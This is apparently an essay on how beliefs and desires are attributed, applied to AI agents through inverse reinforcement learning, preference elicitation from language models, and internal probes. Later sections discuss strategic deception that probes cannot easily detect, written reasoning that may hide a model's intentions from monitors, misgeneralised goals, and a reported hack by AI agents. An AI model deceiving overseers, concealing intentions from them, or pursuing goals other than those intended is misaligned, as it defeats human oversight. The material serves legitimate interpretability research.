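On Pober's own theory, a desire is a state of the system that predicts reward. He supports this with an experiment published in 1992, in which monkeys learned that pressing the left-hand lever when a light blinked would get them apple juice. At first their learning signals came when the juice arrived. Later the signals came when the light blinked, and the juice produced none. A desire has to cause an act before the agent gets what she wants, so Pober concludes that it cannot be a state that responds only once she has it. Arpaly and Schroeder had rejected this option because a prediction can be false and a desire cannot. Pober denies that this shows that desires cannot represent how things will be.

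The choice of theory matters for the man who eats cake every evening although he says he wants to stop. Addicts' reward systems persistently predict more reward from the drug than they receive. If cake affects him in the same way, he wants it on Pober's theory, but on Arpaly and Schroeder's his craving is an inflated prediction of reward, not a desire for cake. The facts about his brain are the same on both theories, but a helper deciding whether to hide the cake would get different answers about what he wants.

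### Whether the roles already assume content

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Schroeder's theory is that to desire *p* is to use representations of *p* to drive reward-based learning. This distinguishes desires from other representations, but another theory must explain why a representation is of tea and not of coffee. According to the encyclopedia, the theory also implies that a creature could have desires even if it could not move or feel, which many people will find hard to believe. Such a creature would be especially hard to interpret, because it would never act on its desires.

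Evidence alone does not settle what a belief is about. Papineau's example is the belief that there is an ice cream in front of you, which can be caused by a real ice cream, a plastic one or a hologram. If a belief were about whatever causes it, this one would be about a real ice cream or a plastic one or a hologram, and it could never be false. The interpreter therefore needs to separate the causes that the belief is about from those that merely mislead. He cannot do this by calling some of them "good evidence", because he would already have to know what the belief is about to tell which ones those are.

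Papineau tries to specify all the roles without using words such as "true" or "satisfied". Desires are states whose purpose is to prompt acts that bring about particular results, while beliefs are states whose purpose is to prompt acts that suit particular circumstances. A further mechanism produces new beliefs from old ones, and its purpose is to make the new beliefs match their circumstances whenever the old ones match theirs. He needs this role because the success principle assumes that the agent reasons validly, and validity is usually defined in terms of truth. The three purposes depend on one another, as those of the heart and lungs do, but a biologist could in principle discover them together.

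Lewis defined interdependent states without circularity in a more general way, by describing the whole pattern at once and looking for whatever states fit it. But more than one assignment may fit. Swapping "no life" and "civilisation" for everybody leaves the pattern of Ruth's, Mia's and Sam's attitudes intact. To rule out the swap, a role has to connect a belief or desire with something in particular, as when Papineau says that the desire for water was selected for leading people to H₂O.

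Ruth has no such direct connection with a planet that has never affected her or anyone else. But Papineau thinks that beliefs are made up of concepts, and that a concept gets its meaning from the beliefs that guide successful acts. Ruth uses her concept of life when she waters a plant or buries a dead bird. If her belief about the planet uses the same concept, the interpreter cannot swap life and its absence in that belief without also swapping them in her beliefs about the garden. The permuted interpretation then fails, provided that Ruth's thoughts have reusable parts that keep their meaning when she thinks about places she will never reach.

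## Testing an attribution in new environments and inside the system

An interpreter can rerun an AI system in many environments and record its internal computation in far more detail than she could with a person. She can put the system in a maze, move the walls and run it again, and she can save every number it computes on the way to a decision. This can help her catch a mistaken attribution, but she still has to assume something about the system's beliefs before she can infer its goals from its choices.

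### Choosing the environments

Suppose an agent always takes the shortest route to one square of a maze, *x*. It may want only to reach *x*, or it may also have a weaker desire to reach another square, *y*, and go through *y* whenever a shortest route allows. Both reward functions fit its behaviour in that maze. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this case to argue that the observer should change the maze. In a second maze, the agent's route shows that *y* attracts it. In a third, it chooses *y*, 4 steps away, over *x*, 11 steps away. If the agent can stay on the square it reaches, and values a reward one step away at 0.8 of its value now, then *y* must be worth more than 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what *x* is worth.

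No experiment can determine the zero and unit of the rewards, or rule out that the agent finds every square equally rewarding. But if the agent does prefer some squares to others, an observer who can build any environment she likes can find out everything else about its rewards.

Suppose an agent can be in any of eight rooms. An observer pairs the rooms and sets up each one so that one move keeps the agent there and the other takes it to the partner room. Its choices show which room in each pair it likes at least as much as the other. She finds the best room in three rounds and the worst in three more, and sets their values at 1 and 0. In each of the other six rooms, she then offers the agent a choice between staying permanently and taking a gamble. The gamble sends it permanently to the best room with a probability she sets, and otherwise to the worst. If the agent takes the gamble at a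 probability of 0.6 and refuses it at 0.5, the room is worth between 0.5 and 0.6. By halving the range each time, she can find all six values to within 0.01 in seven more experiments.

This is very close to Ramsey's procedure, except that the observer builds the gambles instead of having to convince the agent that she can arrange the world. She still has to assume that the agent knows the chances she has built in. If the agent thinks it is half as likely to reach the best room as it really is, and is indifferent when the real chance is 0.6, its current room is worth 0.3 to it. Amin and Singh rule out this error by defining the agent as one that acts optimally in every environment it faces.

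They also considered an observer who can only add and remove walls. Their simulated agents moved around 10 by 10 mazes in which one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. Even the best estimates from a single maze were out by more than 5, on average, on the square they got most wrong. They got better results by choosing each new maze so that the agent's behaviour would rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible. Arghal and colleagues accept that such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but doubt that the experiments' assumptions hold for agents built on language models, which are often far from optimal and may not behave consistently from one environment to the next.

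### Known rewards and unknown beliefs

An observer who already knows an agent's rewards can run the same kind of experiment to find its beliefs. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of an agent choosing between two drugs for a disease with two strains. The red drug works only on the first strain and the blue drug only on the second. The agent wants to cure as many patients as possible but cannot see which strain a patient has. The observer gradually raises the share of patients with the first strain and tells the agent the share each time. If the agent switches from blue to red at 0.4, it must expect the two drugs to do equally well at that share. It therefore believes that 0.4 times the red drug's cure rate equals 0.6 times the blue drug's, so it believes the red drug works on the first strain 1.5 times as often as the blue drug works on the second.

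The inference depends on knowing the agent's goal. An agent that thought the drugs equally good but cared 1.5 times as much about patients with the first strain would switch at the same point.

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved a theorem based on this method. For almost all decision problems of a certain kind, if an agent does nearly as well as possible under a large family of changes to its environment, an observer can work out from its choices roughly what the agent treats as causing what, and exactly if the agent does perfectly. The theorem applies only if the agent knows which change is in force and its decision does not alter the facts that determine how good the decision was. Levine points out that the theorem leaves open whether the agent represents these causes internally. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, he notes that behaviour cannot reveal both an agent's goal and its beliefs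 without further assumptions.

### An agent that is right about its training

The developers of an AI system rarely know all its beliefs, but they may be confident that it has learned what its actions do in the environment where they trained it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how far this helps to predict what the system will do in a new environment. They assume that the system maximises expected utility according to a causal model, and call it grounded if the model gives the correct probabilities for the results of every action in the training environment. The observer sees the system's circumstances, decisions and outcomes, as well as the utility of each outcome, so any remaining rival interpretations differ only about the system's beliefs.

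In their example, a medical AI prescribes one of two treatments, here a tablet and an injection. Patients come in five equally common types that neither the AI nor the observer can see. In training, two of the types have a certain level of blood pressure, and the other three do not. The developers now want to use the AI for people who also take a second drug that fixes everyone's blood pressure at that level. Two models of the disease agree on everything in training, but not on what happens to these people:

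| Patient type | Already has the fixed blood pressure | What helps, in training | What helps with the second drug, first model | What helps with the second drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | injection | injection | injection |
| 2 | no | injection | neither | tablet |
| 3 | no | tablet | injection | tablet |
| 4 | yes | both | both | both |
| 5 | no | neither | injection | tablet |

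In training, the injection helps three types out of five and the tablet helps two, so an AI with either model prescribes the injection. For people on the second drug, the first model predicts that the injection helps four fifths of patients and the tablet one fifth. The second predicts that the tablet helps four fifths and the injection two fifths. An AI with the second model will therefore switch to the tablet for these patients, and the developers could not have predicted this from its behaviour in training.

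The observations limit what the AI can believe. Only types 1 and 4 already have the right blood pressure, and among them the injection helps everyone and the tablet helps half. The injection must therefore help at least 0.4 of the whole population, and the tablet at least 0.2. Training gives no information about the other 0.6. If the tablet helps all of them and the injection none, the injection's advantage is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. If the injection helps all of them and the tablet none, the tablet's advantage is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The AI could believe that either treatment is the worse one, and the observer can't rule out either belief.

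An observer can rule out a treatment only when its best case is worse than the worst case of some alternative. Suppose that 0.8 of the patients in training had the right blood pressure, with the same results among them. The injection would then help at least 0.8 of patients on the second drug, and the tablet at most 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the AI would certainly not prescribe the tablet. The tablet can be ruled out in this example only if the share of patients with the right blood pressure is above two thirds. Bellot and colleagues prove that the condition is exact for changes of this kind. Whenever it fails for every treatment, two models fit all the observed behaviour but recommend different treatments.

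Training in several environments narrows the range. But the observer cannot rule out any decision if the AI knows only that something about blood pressure has changed and she doesn't know how it will interpret the change. In an older population where 90 per cent of patients have the relevant blood pressure, for unknown reasons, the limits are −0.55 for the injection's advantage and −1 for the tablet's.

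The limits also loosen when the AI's beliefs about its training are only approximately right. If its probability for any event in training may be off by up to 0.1, the two limits fall modestly, from −0.4 and −0.8 to about −0.55 and −0.88. A more worrying possibility is that the AI has learned to pursue something slightly different from what the developers measured, such as its own idea of health. If its idea agrees with the medical marker at least 90 per cent of the time when the marker shows health, the limits are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's idea relates to the marker, both limits fall to −1, and years of good prescribing give her no reason to expect any particular decision.

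Some beliefs can't be inferred from behaviour even in the training environment. Suppose an observer wants to know whether an AI thinks the treatment it gives patients is fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another social group. Bellot and colleagues show that, whatever the AI does, it may believe that the treatment is perfectly fair or that it is very unfair. Fairness in this sense depends on what would have happened to the same person in other circumstances, which can't be determined from any record of decisions and outcomes.

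### Asking a language model what it prefers

An interpreter can vary a language model's options by describing them, without building anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, repeating each pair several times and in both orders. They then fitted an average utility and an amount of random variation to each description, to match how often the model chose each option. If a model picks one description over another 84 per cent of the time, for example, their average utilities differ by one standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities.

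The fit was better for more capable models, whose preferences were also more consistent. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, as the music students' preferences for Bach, Haydn and Brahms had. But consistency does not show what a model is assigning utility to.

Mazeika and colleagues told the models that the descriptions were observations and asked, "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" Each option is therefore a piece of news, as in Jeffrey's theory, and its value depends on what else the hearer infers from it. Suppose a model cares equally about everyone and has to choose between a report that 1,000 people in one country have recovered from an illness and a report that 1,000 people in another have. If it also thinks the first report implies a 50% chance that a new clinic there has cured 2,000 more, that report is worth 1,000 + 0.5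 × 2,000 = 2,000 recoveries to it. An observer who ignores this belief will conclude that the model values lives in the first country twice as highly.

The study's best-known results are comparisons of this sort. Mazeika and colleagues calculate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. This ratio may reflect a real bias in what the model values, what the model infers from each description, or both. The fitted utilities cannot show how much each contributes, so telling them apart would require separate evidence about the model's beliefs.

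In one test of how the models deal with uncertainty, the options were gambles with stated chances, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. The more capable models valued a gamble at closer to the average value of its outcomes. This test takes the stated chance to be the model's degree of belief, as Mosteller and Nogee did with their subjects at Harvard. In another test, the models had to supply the chances themselves. The value of a Democratic victory in the 2028 presidential election should equal the average value of victories by the individual Democratic candidates, weighted by how likely each is, and this was roughly true for the more capable models. How much this shows depends on where the weights come from. If the observer asks the model for them, she relies on what it says as well as what it chooses. If she picks whatever weights give the right average, the test can hardly fail.

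A third test gives better evidence that beliefs affect the rankings. Mazeika and colleagues described situations that could end well or badly, with realistic probabilities for each ending. The larger models valued each situation roughly as they would if they wanted it only for its possible endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones. The rankings therefore seem to reflect what the models expect to happen, so an observer cannot assume that a high ranking reflects a basic desire.

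They also trained linear probes, which are simple formulas that predict a model's utilities from its internal activations. In larger models, the probes did almost as well as the fitted utilities. Because the probes were trained on the same choices, they will reproduce any mixture of belief and value in those choices.

Varying the prompt can also change the beliefs that the interpreter hoped to hold fixed. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Alibaba's Qwen, and found it very hard to get Gemini to admit otherwise. Prompts that asked it to pretend to be Qwen, or to play a less plausible character, did not have this effect. The researchers suggest that the first prompt changed what the model believed about itself. If so, a model that calls itself Qwen after such a prompt is not lying, and an interpreter who took its beliefs from an earlier conversation would wrongly attribute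 to it a motive to deceive.

### Reading a map from inside the agent

Arghal and colleagues looked for evidence of an agent's beliefs other than its choices. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that OpenAI released for anyone to run and inspect, to walk to a goal square in a maze. The agent saw the whole maze as text. They varied the maze's size from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and the density of its walls from none to a full labyrinth.

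The agent made more mistakes in larger mazes and mazes with more walls. Reflecting or rotating the maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This counts against some simple explanations of its success, such as a habit of heading for one corner.

In another maze, the agent needed a key to open a door on its way to the goal, which it reached every time. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door, which made the key useless, but left the key in place. The agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and the key lay on one, the agent picked it up in 67 per cent of runs.

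They conjecture that the model has learned to associate keys with progress, as in many games, and doesn't always suppress the association. That leaves open whether the model wants keys or expects them to be useful. As with Ramsey's traveller, measuring how far it will detour for a key would not settle this. Stating in the prompt that the maze has no door might be more informative. If the model picked up keys only because it thought it might need them, it should then leave them alone.

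To find out what the agent believed about the maze's layout, Arghal and colleagues recorded its internal activations just before it began to reason. They trained a probe, a small neural network, to predict the contents of each square from these activations. In 11 by 11 mazes, the probe identified about 76 per cent of squares correctly, compared with about 39 per cent for a simpler linear probe. It often marked several squares near the true goal as the goal, and it was poor at finding walls. But even in the largest mazes, its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were, on average, less than two steps off.

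They then compared each of the agent's moves with the best move on the decoded map. On average, 82.5 per cent of its moves were best moves on that map. Of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze, 57.9 per cent were correct on the decoded map. That share was 88.4 per cent in the most open mazes where the agent made any mistakes and 37.4 per cent in the densest.

The figure for mistakes helps to separate a false belief from a different goal. Suppose the agent steps left when the goal is to its right. From the step alone, the interpreter could say that the agent wants something on the left, or that it wants the goal and thinks the goal is on the left. If the decoded map also puts the goal on the left, she has an independent reason to prefer the second interpretation. If the map puts the goal on the right, a false belief is a poor explanation, and she should look for another goal or a failure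 of planning.

The 42 per cent of mistakes that the maps do not explain are not good evidence that the agent had a different goal. The agent may have planned badly, or the probe may have misread its beliefs. There are only four possible moves, so some of the mistakes that do match the maps must match by chance.

Arghal and colleagues trained the probe to report what was really in each square, not what the agent believed was there, so an error in the decoded map may be the probe's and not the agent's. If the two kinds of error were unrelated, the agent's mistakes would match the probe's only by chance, but in the more open mazes the match seems too close for that. Overall, however, the real maze predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. Arghal and colleagues blame their decision to pick a single square each for the agent and the goal from a blurred map. When they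 allowed for several possible squares, the maps explained more moves than the real maze did, but every extra square also makes it easier for a move to count as correct.

Arghal and colleagues also looked for plans, by training a probe to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The probe got the first move right 66 per cent of the time using recordings made after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 per cent using recordings made before and 25 per cent for guessing. Over five or more moves, however, it did better with the earlier recordings, and the maps were also more accurate before the reasoning than after it. The researchers think the model's attention may narrow from the whole maze to the next step, so an interpreter's picture of what the agent believes may depend on when she looks.

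### Whether the agent uses what the probe finds

A probe can pick up information that the system never uses. Levine gives the standard remedy, which is to change the internal state and see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. Researchers call this activation patching when they copy the new state from a run on a different input. In the maze, they would copy part of the state from a run with the goal on the other side, and the agent should then head to that side.

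Arghal and colleagues replaced parts of a model's internal state to test whether the map they had decoded from it guides the agent's moves. The agent's choices changed only when they replaced the state in all layers together, and only at the text of the maze or just before the answer. Replacing the state in one layer, at the points where they had read the maps, did not change its choices. The model probably stores the layout across more of its internal state than the probe needs to read, and the experiments do not establish that the decoded map guides the moves. Levine describes a case where the evidence from reading the state agrees with the evidence from changing it. In several chat models, one direction in the space of internal states predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and pushing the state one way or the other along that direction makes the model refuse or comply.

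Even a successful intervention on an internal state does not show which belief or desire that state is. If increasing some internal quantity makes an agent head left, the quantity may represent the goal as being on the left, or it may make the left more attractive. To tell which, the interpreter has to make the same change in other situations and see whether it alters what the agent expects or what it pursues. For example, she might give the agent a reason to avoid the goal. Increasing the quantity should then send the agent right if it represents the goal as being on the left, but should still send it left if it makes the left more attractive.

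Researchers also need behaviour to train probes. In the maze they could label every square correctly and assume that the agent's beliefs were roughly accurate. Smith and colleagues stress that nobody has such labels for strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief for a purpose. To label an example, a researcher already has to know what the system believes and wants. Training a model on invented documents until it seems to accept a false fact does not solve the problem, because the researcher still has to question and test the model to check that it believes the fact.

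The reasoning that many language models write out before answering is another kind of internal evidence. Levine reports that people investigating the July 2026 hack of the website Hugging Face by AI agents relied on readable transcripts of the agents reasoning about how to do it. A plain statement of intent in such a transcript is strong evidence of a goal. Smith and colleagues agree, but note that the written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer, and that a model might learn to leave its intentions out. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down.

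### Whether there is a goal to find

Many researchers, following Dennett, would say that an attribution only needs to make good predictions. Smith and colleagues give the example of a programmer who says that Gemini is confused because it thinks he is using one tool when he is using another. He corrects the prompt and gets the code he wants, without needing to know how the model stores its belief. The same explanation would work for a model built differently, whereas researchers may have to train a new probe for each system.

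The computer scientist Matt MacDermott and colleagues have turned this idea into a measure, on which a system pursues a goal to the extent that an observer can predict its decisions by supposing that it is trying to achieve that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object to this and to most other ways of measuring goals. In one of their examples, a mouse is in a maze where every path ends in the same black hole. Wandering at random reaches the hole as well as any other strategy, so whether the mouse counts as seeking it depends on how the observer has set up the problem.

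Another objection is that an observer can always divide the possible goals more finely. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. This seems to me less damaging than its proponents suggest, since many of their own questions describe experiments. An observer can replace the cheese with cream cheese or feed the mouse first, much as Amin and Singh's observer moves the walls. However, she can never try every variation, and the definition sets no stopping point.

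Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking inside a system to find its goals. Different systems may pursue the same goal through quite different internal states. A mouse may also find cheese by looking for something yellow, without anything inside it representing cheese as such. To test the first point, they trained up to 1,000 very simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights, the numbers it keeps after training, which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is a warning about one method, and Arghal and colleagues had more success with another. They read the numbers that a single model produces while it works on a task, and recovered a good deal about how the model represented the goal's location.

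Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a measure of goals describes how well an observer's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. They would rather put AI systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch what they do. Such simulations could well expose dangerous behaviour that nobody thought to look for. But Bellot and colleagues' medical AI would pass every simulation that left out the second drug, and a developer trying to predict what it would do for those patients would still have to find out which model of the disease it had learned.
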